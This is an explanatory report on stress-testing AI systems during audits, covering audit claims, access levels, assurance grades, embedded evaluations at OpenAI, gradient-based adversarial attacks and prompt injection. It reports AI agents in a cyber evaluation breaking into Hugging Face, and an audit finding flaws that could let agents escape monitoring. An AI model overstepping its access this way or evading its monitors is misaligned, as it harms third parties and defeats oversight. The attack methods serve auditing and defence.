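# Stress-Testing AI Systems in an Audit: Adversarial Inputs, Data Shifts and Governance Gaps

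## What stress-testing adds to an audit

In an audit of an AI system, someone who did not build the system examines it and its operator against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The organisation being examined is the auditee. Much of an audit is reading documents, interviewing staff and checking the scores a developer reported. Stress-testing is the part in which the auditor tries to make something fail under conditions chosen in advance. The auditor may write an input that could trick the system, run the system on data unlike the data its developers used, or stage a fault and watch whether anyone in the organisation deals with it.

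### What a held-out score leaves open

Developers of machine-learning systems usually report a score on held-out data. They collect examples with known answers, set some aside at random, train the model on the rest, and then measure how often it is right on the ones set aside. This is a good way to catch a model that has only memorised its training examples. But both sets come from the same institutions and the same period, and were recorded in the same way.

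D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, set out exactly how far such a score reaches. Let $P$ be the distribution behind the training data, meaning the mix of cases that the source produces. Let $\ell(f(x), y)$ be the loss, a number for how wrong the model $f$ is on a case $x$ whose right answer is $y$. The held-out score estimates

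$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

which is the average loss over cases from $P$. It therefore supports a guarantee about average performance on future cases from $P$. If the cases in use come from some other distribution $P'$, the average loss on them is a different quantity, $R_{P'}(f)$, and the held-out data contain no direct measurement of it.

D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already judged cancerous, so ink was associated with cancer in the collected images. Held-out images from the same collection carry the same ink, so relying on it improves a model's test score. In use, though, the network would help the doctor reach that judgement, before anyone had drawn the ink. In their own experiments, D'Amour and colleagues also found that models trained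 by the same procedure, with nearly equal held-out scores, can behave very differently on data from other sources.

### Audit claims, and tests that can refute them

An auditor needs a definition of failure before looking for one. D'Amour and colleagues call an explicit statement of how a model should behave a "contract", and they describe a stress test as an attempt to falsify a contract by observing the model's outputs on specially designed inputs. An audit claim likewise states required behaviour, but it can also cover the people who run the system. It must be precise enough for a test to show it false. In an audit, a stress test uses inputs or situations designed to break such a claim, rather than typical cases. *Auditing of AI* (2024) lists hard regulation, the organisation's own values and policies, and technical standards as sources of the criteria behind a claim.

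The dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, shows why a specification of fairness must be precise. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica called the tool unfair to Black defendants. ProPublica cited a racial disparity in false positive rates, which measure how often the tool flagged people who did not go on to reoffend. The developer replied that the tool was fair because it was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same chance of reoffending in every group. Both sides used the same data, but without an agreed specification of fairness, neither could refute the other.

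A hypothetical hospital will serve as the running example. It operates an AI assistant that sorts incoming patient messages as urgent or routine and can look up patients' records. The hospital makes three claims about it:

- (a) The assistant misses at most 5% of urgent messages, and at most 10% in any group that makes up at least 5% of them. To miss a message is to sort an urgent one as routine.
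- (b) Text hidden in a message cannot make the assistant disclose another patient's record.
- (c) A reported fault reaches a named officer within 24 hours, and that officer can switch the assistant off.

The second half of claim (a) is needed because the overall miss rate can be low while the rate for one group is high. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 urgent messages, of which 50 are in a language that few of the hospital's patients use. The assistant misses 20 of those 50 and 25 of the other 950. That makes 45 misses in 1,000, or 4.5%, which is within the 5% limit. But the miss rate for patients who write in the less common language is 40%, four times what the claim allows.

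Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. One disclosed record refutes claim (b), but no number of harmless messages can prove it. Claim (a) tolerates some misses, so one missed urgent message is only weak evidence against it, and the auditor has to count misses over enough messages to distinguish a 5% rate from an 8% rate. Claim (c) concerns people and procedures, so a held-out score has no bearing on it, but a single fault report that takes two days to arrive would show it is false.

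### Audits, benchmarks, red teams and monitoring

People in the AI field use the word "audit" loosely. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and reviewed the 58 that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. They compared this literature with aerospace, where an audit has an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from tests at the same level as the requirement. A requirement on the whole aircraft, for example, needs a test of the whole aircraft. The AI literature has large gaps by comparison, and nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents propose an audit approach rather than apply an existing one.

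Researchers also disagree about who may conduct an audit. *AI auditing* (2024) accepts a company's own employees if they are adequately separate from the team that built the system or if their process is distinct from the engineering process. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) classes such work as self-assessment. It also holds that an effective external audit must reach a determination, such as pass or fail, because the people who rely on the audit need something to act on. A risk assessment, by contrast, can end in a ranked list of concerns. Requiring a determination seems right for stress tests in particular, because a collection of striking failures does little to help a hospital board decide whether to keep using the assistant.

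A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats benchmarks as one form of evaluation and distinguishes evaluation from the audit, the formal process around it. An auditor of the hospital's assistant might run a public benchmark of medical questions, but a high score would not settle any of the three claims, since none of them is about medical questions in general. Developers can also engineer a system to do well on a known test. Vadlamani and colleagues cite a 1990s dispute over a software speed benchmark and the Volkswagen emissions scandal as examples from outside AI.

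In a red-team exercise, testers act as adversaries and look for ways to make the system misbehave. Auditors often need exactly these techniques, but the exercise may lack a claim fixed in advance and a record of how many attempts the testers made. If a red team reports three successful attacks on the assistant, the hospital learns that the system has three vulnerabilities. To judge claim (b), an auditor also has to know what the attackers could see and change, and whether each attack produced another patient's record or only an odd reply.

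Routine monitoring covers real messages, which a test set can only imitate, but only those the system happens to receive, so the logs hold no trace of an attack that nobody has tried. The right answers may also come late or never. The hospital, for example, may not learn for weeks that a message sorted as routine was urgent. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for bringing audits closer to monitoring by using statistical methods to check continuously whether a deployed system violates its constraints. Even then, auditors have to wait for a dangerous situation to occur, whereas in a stress test they can create it.

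### Where stress-testing comes from

Stress-testing is older than modern AI and comes partly from software testing. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) describe how one of them was working from home over a telephone line on a stormy night when noise on the line added stray characters to his commands. The characters crashed programs that everybody assumed to be reliable. The three then wrote a generator of random characters called fuzz and tried it on 88 utility programs across seven versions of the UNIX operating system. On any version they tested, they could crash 25% to 33% of the programs. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) made the method more systematic in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*. They called 233 operating-system functions with combinations of ordinary and exceptional values, checking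 only whether each function crashed or hung. They found problems in 42% to 63% of the functions, depending on the system. They explain that testing under representative workloads may miss faults that only unexpected values bring out. They also mention the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on flight 501, one root cause of which was navigation software reused from Ariane 4 under different flight conditions.

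According to *Causal Data Science for Financial Stress Testing* (2017), banks began testing their own soundness in the early 1990s, international rules made stress tests part of their market-risk models in 1996, and the US Federal Reserve started an annual programme in 2011. During the financial crisis, supervisors also tested the 19 largest US bank holding companies. Bernanke (2009), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, describes how they stipulated a recession worse than forecasters expected and estimated each firm's losses in it. The losses totalled about $600 billion for 2009 and 2010, and 10 of the 19 firms needed a larger capital buffer. Bernanke called the exercise a "what-if" rather than a forecast, and named risks that it did not address, including operational and liquidity risk. The same limits apply to stress tests of AI systems. A test can show how a system behaves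 under a given condition but not how likely that condition is, and passing it is no evidence about conditions that the testers left out. Engineers ran similar tests on European nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011, using a method developed by ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, to reassess each plant's safety margins under earthquakes, floods and the loss of outside electricity.

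Financial supervisors also use reverse stress testing. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explains that this method starts from the failure of the institution and works back to the conditions that would cause it. It is useful when nobody can list the dangerous scenarios beforehand, which the paper argues is the normal situation with AI systems that act on their own. An auditor can test the hospital's claim (b) in the same way, by starting from the outcome, a disclosed record, and searching for a text that produces it.

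### Three techniques and what each can find

Three techniques are common in AI audits. Auditors can simulate adversarial inputs, which are chosen or built to make the system fail. They can test the system under distribution shift, where the data it receives in use differs from the data it was built or tested on. They can also look for governance gaps, which are situations for which the organisation has no control, or has one that exists on paper but does not work in practice. A control is a rule, person or mechanism that prevents, detects or corrects a failure. The table shows the kind of finding each technique yields, with examples from the hypothetical hospital.

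| Technique | What the auditor changes | Kind of finding | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating adversarial inputs | The content of single inputs | An input that causes a failure | A message whose hidden text makes the assistant disclose another patient's record |
| Testing under distribution shift | The source or mix of the test data | A failure rate under a stated change | The share of urgent messages missed at a clinic that supplied no training data |
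| Checking for governance gaps | The situation that staff and rules have to handle | A failure that nobody is bound, or able, to correct | A fault reported on a Friday night that reaches the officer on Monday |

The auditee can act on each kind of finding in a different way. Engineers can replay an input that causes a failure and try to block it. A failure rate doesn't identify a single case to repair, but the hospital can use it to decide whether the new clinic should adopt the assistant. Managers have to fix a governance gap, because changing the model won't close it.

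An audit that relies on one technique can miss a failure with several causes. Davis and colleagues begin their review with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Incident analyses found that the company had updated and deployed the control software without adequate review, and that pilots had not been properly trained to counter the resulting errors. A test of the software alone would have covered the first problem but not the second. Yet AI evaluation still concentrates on the model. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. Practitioners' guidance is broader, at least on paper. A 2025 article from ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, combines simulated adversarial inputs, monitoring for model drift, and controls over who may change the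 model in a single checklist. In the hospital, one incident can involve all three. A new clinic joins, the assistant begins to miss urgent messages from its patients, and a nurse's report of the problem goes to the mailbox of someone who has left.

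## Setting the scope and securing access

Before testing begins, the auditor and auditee must agree on which claims to examine, what counts as the system, which version to use, what result counts as a failure, who grades the outputs and when testing must stop. They also negotiate access, because an auditor who can only send messages to the hospital's assistant cannot find out who receives a nurse's fault report.

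### Claims and the unit of testing

The auditee's own claims are the natural place to start. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from an organisation that tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. But an auditee can choose to claim only what it does well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI systems, asks auditors to also judge a company's practices against its written policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practice. None of the hospital's three claims, for instance, concerns false alarms. An assistant that marked every message as urgent would fully satisfy claim (a) and overload the nurses. The auditor can propose a fourth claim about false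 alarms or report that nobody tested for them.

People also use systems in ways the operator never intended. As Vadlamani and colleagues point out, an audit may cover only use "within reason", and someone has to decide what that means. If patients send photographs of rashes to an assistant meant for text, the auditor and the hospital should agree before the audit whether a wrong answer counts as a miss.

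An audit can test the model alone, the product with its filters and tools, or the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining a part of a system, or a simplified version, and drawing the wrong conclusion about the whole. This error can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the hypothetical hospital rents the language model behind its assistant from a developer. An auditor tests the model alone in a chat window, and it discloses no patient's record in 1,000 attempts because it has no access to any. In the product, the same model can look records up, and hidden text in a message might make it fetch the wrong one.

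Testing one part alone can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Suppose instead that the model, on its own, follows hidden instructions in 300 of 1,000 messages. That result is alarming, but the hospital may have built the lookup tool to return only the logged-in patient's record. The model then cannot get another patient's record through that tool, however often it follows hidden instructions.

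Auditors can also pick the wrong system to test. Developers run many variants of their models, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so a good result on the best-known variant may not hold for the others. An audit of a well-guarded public interface can also miss poor security around the stored models. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the public filters.

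For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues treat the whole company as the most important unit. That makes sense for a developer with many models, but an audit of one message-sorting assistant need not cover every department of a hospital. The aerospace rule of testing at the level of the requirement takes less work. Claims (a) and (b) concern the assistant as patients use it, with its filters and tools, and claim (c) concerns the organisation.

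### Version and threshold

Identifying the system under test requires more than the model's name. OpenAI notes that the setup around a model, which it calls the "harness", can change how the system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. Brundage and colleagues list many other settings that can alter the risk while the model stays the same, including filter thresholds, memory, data sources and the rules that route requests between models. The hospital's auditor would therefore record the model's version, its standing instructions, the filter settings, the tools it can use and the date. If the tests run on a copy, the auditor also has to check that its settings match those of the live assistant. An update during testing would leave the auditor with results from two different systems, so the parties should either freeze the version or agree to rerun the earlier tests.

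They should fix the threshold before anyone sees a result. Suppose the assistant misses 52 of 1,000 urgent messages, which is over the 5% limit. The hospital objects that three of the 52 were not really urgent. Without them, the count is 49 in 997, or 4.9%, and the assistant passes. The objection may be correct, but nobody has looked as hard at the messages the assistant sorted correctly. A fairer procedure is to agree on a rule for ambiguous messages and apply it to the whole set before the test.

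Thresholds for safety are often vaguer than this. Vadlamani and colleagues note that regulations already contain numerical standards of fairness, such as the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Much work on AI safety, by contrast, assumes that researchers will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it. Even for claim (b), the parties have to decide whether the assistant discloses a record merely by confirming that a named person is a patient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define such criteria themselves, rather than validate the ones a company has selected.

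### Graders and stopping rules

For claim (a), two nurses could label each message as urgent or routine without seeing the assistant's answer, and a doctor could settle their disagreements. None of the three should report to the team that runs the assistant. Claim (b) is easier to grade because the auditor can fill a test database with invented patients and have a program search the replies for those patients' details.

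AI models can grade far more material than people can, but less reliably. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers investigated the break-in with only six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An auditor who uses an AI grader should at least have people regrade a random sample, so that readers know how often the grader errs.

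The Hugging Face attack also shows that a test can do real damage. The hospital's auditor should stop at once if a real patient's record appears in a reply, if test messages delay real ones, or if test traffic reaches a system outside the agreed scope. The agreement should name who can order the halt and whom they must tell. It should also set a limit on testing, such as a number of attempts or days, because otherwise the hospital could ask for more tests until the miss rate happens to look acceptable.

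### What each kind of access permits

The table lists the four kinds of access that Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and what an auditor can do with each.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Running test sets, writing attacks by hand, searching automatically for attacks by trial and error |
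| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Using that information to guide the search for attacks |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights and the values it computes along the way | Calculating which changes to an input would cause a failure, studying internal mechanisms, training the model further to expose hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, deployment details, results of internal tests | Tracing a problem to the data or to a decision by the developer, aiming other tests better |

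Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries alone are insufficient. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures. They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer who knows the test questions can change the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Google, however, argued in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Google has a point about claim (a), though, because auditors can measure a miss rate directly from inputs and outputs, given a large enough set of realistic messages. Access to the model's internals matters more for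 claim (b), where a single rare input may be enough for an attacker.

An auditor's access also depends on who the auditor is. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically have white-box access and trusted third parties grey-box access, while outside researchers and users can only send queries. The hospital's auditor may have a mixture, because the developer that rents out the model may allow only queries, while the hospital can let the auditor inspect its logs and procedures and interview its staff.

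As of January 2024, outside auditors of proprietary systems had received only black-box access and limited documentation, as far as Casper and colleagues could tell from public information. Much testing still works this way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, reports that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. But the debate has shifted from the models to the companies that develop them. Charnock and colleagues argue that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, and recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents.

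### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much confidence the auditor's access justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for audits of leading AI developers.

| Level | What it requires | What an auditor might conclude | What could still go unnoticed | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | Achievable now |
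| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access; logs, decision records and past incidents; interviews across several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
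| AAL-4, very high | Continuous work by several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The main difference between the levels is how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's formal statements. At AAL-2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and they check that the model they tested is the one the company deploys. Auditors at either level can find mistakes and sloppy practice but are unlikely to detect deliberate deception. The two higher levels aim to detect it. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might one day need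 it to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of frontier systems, defined as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

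In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was at least very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 was infeasible. Auditors at these levels have to rule out hidden activity, such as a large training run the company never mentioned. This requires tracking computing power closely enough to show that the company used it as described, which is technically hard. AAL-4 also requires tamper-evident records across the company's infrastructure and tests of the chips themselves. Engineers have built secure environments in which both sides can protect their secrets, but have tried them only on small systems outside production. There are organisational obstacles too. At AAL-3, someone other than the auditee has to pay the auditors, and an oversight body has to be able to inspect the audit. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement. Even the uncertain dates in the table assume that significant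 investment begins soon.

The levels combine depth, duration and breadth, although a real audit can be deep but short or narrow. An auditor should therefore report the access terms as well as any grade.

### The METR and Redwood Research pilot at OpenAI

A pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 was deep in this sense, but short and narrow. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, stress-tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site and gave them devices that stayed on the premises. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, some of which agents could have used to escape monitoring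 or security restrictions.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose those redactions, although they said they expected more transparency in future. METR had obtained better terms earlier in the year, when it assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, but the later summary gives readers no such assurance.

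The evaluators examined the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI later said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated those claims, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* also reported. Outsiders therefore have no independent evidence that the flaws were fixed. A hospital could avoid this problem by including a paid retest in the original contract.

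### Embedded assessments since the pilot

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access". More than 100 researchers and others then signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and be open about their access and the terms of their work.

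On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own safety controls. OpenAI chooses which staff they can talk to and may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. However, it agreed not to hide information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

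Thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's rules on publication. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. METR, in a separate engagement, will study one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's research into how models work internally is primarily for OpenAI's researchers.

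Critics replied that this was far from what Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said that staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is a more serious omission for an auditor of governance.

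### Secrecy against depth

Auditees have good reasons to limit access. The Straits Times reported that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Brundage and colleagues add that at least two leading developers have already had research secrets stolen, and that privacy law and export controls restrict who may see some material. The hospital must protect its patients' records from anyone who does not need them, including auditors.

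Most of these are reasons to limit what an auditor can take away rather than what the auditor can see. Casper and colleagues describe letting auditors run any procedure on a model without being able to copy its parameters. Companies planning a merger take a similar precaution by using a "clean team", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. At the hospital, invented records are enough to test claim (b). Testing claim (a) requires real messages, but the hospital can remove names and keep the messages on its own machines.

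Two of OpenAI's restrictions are harder to defend on these grounds. A confidentiality agreement binds the auditor whoever the interviewee is, so a list of approved employees adds little security, and it lets the auditee leave out the people most likely to disagree. Evaluators can also usually disclose that a redaction weakened a conclusion without revealing what was redacted, and Apollo's agreement allows this. These arguments favor deeper access during the audit and more secrecy at publication. Where a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. If the hospital refuses to show its fault log, the auditor should not report that claim (c) passed.

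### Legal protection for testers

A tester who tries to extract a patient's record does much the same thing as a thief, and may break a service's terms of use or a law against unauthorised access to computers. A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects testers from penalties for this if they meet stated conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers and developers create safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. They would restrict the protection to auditors who follow established best practices, and they warn against a liability gap. For example, if the protection covered everything, a careless auditor could leak real records and the patients might have nobody to hold responsible.

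An invited auditor can get much of this protection by contract. The hospital's written permission should list the systems, accounts, dates and methods it covers. The hospital's permission alone may not be enough, because attack messages also reach the servers of the developer that rents out the model, and the developer could treat them as abuse and close the account. Outside researchers who test a public system uninvited have no contract, so they need a safe harbour most.

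Employees who speak to auditors run risks too. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face inquiry, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may discourage colleagues from talking to the new assessors. For audits at the highest assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues propose protected whistleblowing channels and rewards for employees who report what a company has withheld.

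## Simulating adversarial inputs

An attack test starts from a threat model, which states who the attackers are, what they want, what they can see and change, and how many attempts they can make. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a US government taxonomy, similarly classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. If an auditor reports only that every attack failed, readers can't tell whether the system was strong or the attackers were weak.

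### A threat model for claim (b)

Each part of a threat model determines part of the test's design. The attacker's identity determines where test inputs enter the system, since a patient can write only to the message box while an employee might edit a record. The auditor grades each test by whether the attack achieved the attacker's aim. What the attacker can see and change limits the methods the auditor may use, and the number of attempts the attacker gets limits how many inputs the auditor may try. The table applies the threat model to the hypothetical hospital's claim (b), that text hidden in a message cannot make the assistant disclose another patient's record.

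| Part | Hypothetical threat model for claim (b) |
|---|---|
| Who attacks | Someone with an ordinary patient account and no help from inside the hospital |
| What they want | Any detail from another patient's record, in a reply that reaches them |
| What they can see and change | They see the assistant's replies and know how its filter works. They can change the text and attachments of their own messages, but not the assistant's standing instructions |
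| How many attempts | 300 messages for each of 20 target records, all of invented patients |

The attacker in the table knows about the filter because designs leak. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that security researchers normally assume the adversary knows how the system works. Three hundred strange messages from one account might attract attention, but an attacker could use several accounts or practise on a rented copy of the same model. The table omits some possible attackers, such as a dishonest nurse with access to the records, so a good result would not show whether the system is secure against them.

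### Gradient search on classifiers

If the auditor has a classifier's weights, calculus can guide the search. Take a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. The auditor starts from a photograph that the model classifies correctly and looks for a nearly identical one that it gets wrong. A standard method is projected gradient descent. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives its update rule, which in this report's notation for the loss reads

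$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t}\, \ell(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the model, and $x^t$ the altered photograph after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_{x^t}\,\ell$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each pixel moves by the same step size $\alpha$ towards a larger loss, despite the word "descent" in the attack's name. $B_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of permitted photographs, in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has passed this limit back to it. Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 100, with $\alpha = 3$ and $\epsilon = 8$. Three steps upwards would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108.

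The limit $\epsilon$ expresses the threat model's "what they can change" as a number. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines the attack as one in which the attacker can add any disturbance up to size $\epsilon$ and knows everything about the model, including its weights.

A search can get stuck on a small peak of the loss, so testers repeat it from random starting points. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced this form of the test, used 100,000 starts for each example and continued until the loss stopped rising. The paper argues that the attack is a strong test because nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients, so an attacker with current tools is unlikely to do much better. It also reports that its best models resisted attacks that did not use gradients significantly better than attacks that did. An auditor with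 only query access may therefore overestimate how robust a classifier is.

The method finds failures close to a known input but misses any outside the permitted set. A photograph taken from another angle may differ from the original by far more than $\epsilon$ in every pixel, even though a doctor would see the same lesion.

Gradient search works less well on text because words cannot be changed by small amounts. Attackers can estimate which replacements would help and then switch to the nearest real tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Nasr and colleagues describe one such method that uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise a 20-token ending. They call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work on the text directly, although their own gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against the one defence they tried it on.

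### Adaptive stress testing in a simulator

Some systems fail only after a series of individually unremarkable events. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for finding the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in such a failure. The method was applied to prototypes of ACAS X, software that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Failure is almost always possible in this setting, since another aircraft could swerve at the last second, so engineers learn little from knowing only that a failure can occur.

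Let $s_t$ be the state of the simulation at step $t$, $u_t$ the disturbance at that step, such as a pilot's turn, and $p(u_t \mid s_t)$ the probability density of that disturbance. Let $E$ be the set of failure states and $T$ the final step. The search aims for

$$\max_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(u_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E.$$

A learning algorithm takes the role of the environment and chooses the disturbances. At every step before the end, it receives a reward of $\log p(u_t \mid s_t)$. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so more likely sequences score higher. If the simulation ends in failure, the algorithm receives a large fixed reward. If it ends safely, the algorithm receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, here the distance between the aircraft at their closest. Closer misses therefore get smaller penalties,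 which guides the search towards a collision. If the reward for failure is large enough, the search first finds a failure and then looks for more likely ways to reach it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden. Lee and colleagues therefore let the algorithm choose seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the algorithm can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led to it. The simulator only has to restart, advance one step from a given seed, and output the likelihood of that step, the miss distance and whether a failure occurred. The algorithm builds a tree of seed sequences, returning more often to branches that scored well while still trying less-explored ones.

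A search of 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated flights for each, found near mid-air collisions (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. In encounters of three aircraft, the search exposed a fault in coordination. The aircraft exchanged messages in pairs, and in rare cases all three received contradictory messages and then the same instruction, so none gained height relative to the others. The developers already knew of this problem, which suggests that the search finds real faults.

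Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed to prevent a collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. An auditor could use the same design to check whether an update introduced new failures.

When the search finds no failure, either the system is safe from that starting position or the algorithm missed a failure, and nobody knows which. Which failure ranks as most likely also depends on the probability model. For instance, the simulator omitted the early traffic alerts that pilots receive, so some of the sudden manoeuvres the search found are even rarer in practice than calculated.

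The hospital could use this method to test claim (a), about missed urgent messages. A simulated patient might make typing errors, leave out a symptom or mention it only in a third message, and the miss distance could be the gap between the assistant's urgency score and its cut-off. This test requires data on how often patients write in these ways. For claim (b), the auditor would drop the likelihood term and search for any failure, because an attacker chooses unusual text on purpose.

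### Hostile instructions in content the system reads

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it processes as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection, a third party exploits this by placing instructions in an email, web page or document that the system will read. (In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its rules.) Prompt injection matters most when the system has tools, because the injected instructions could make it delete a file or fetch a record.

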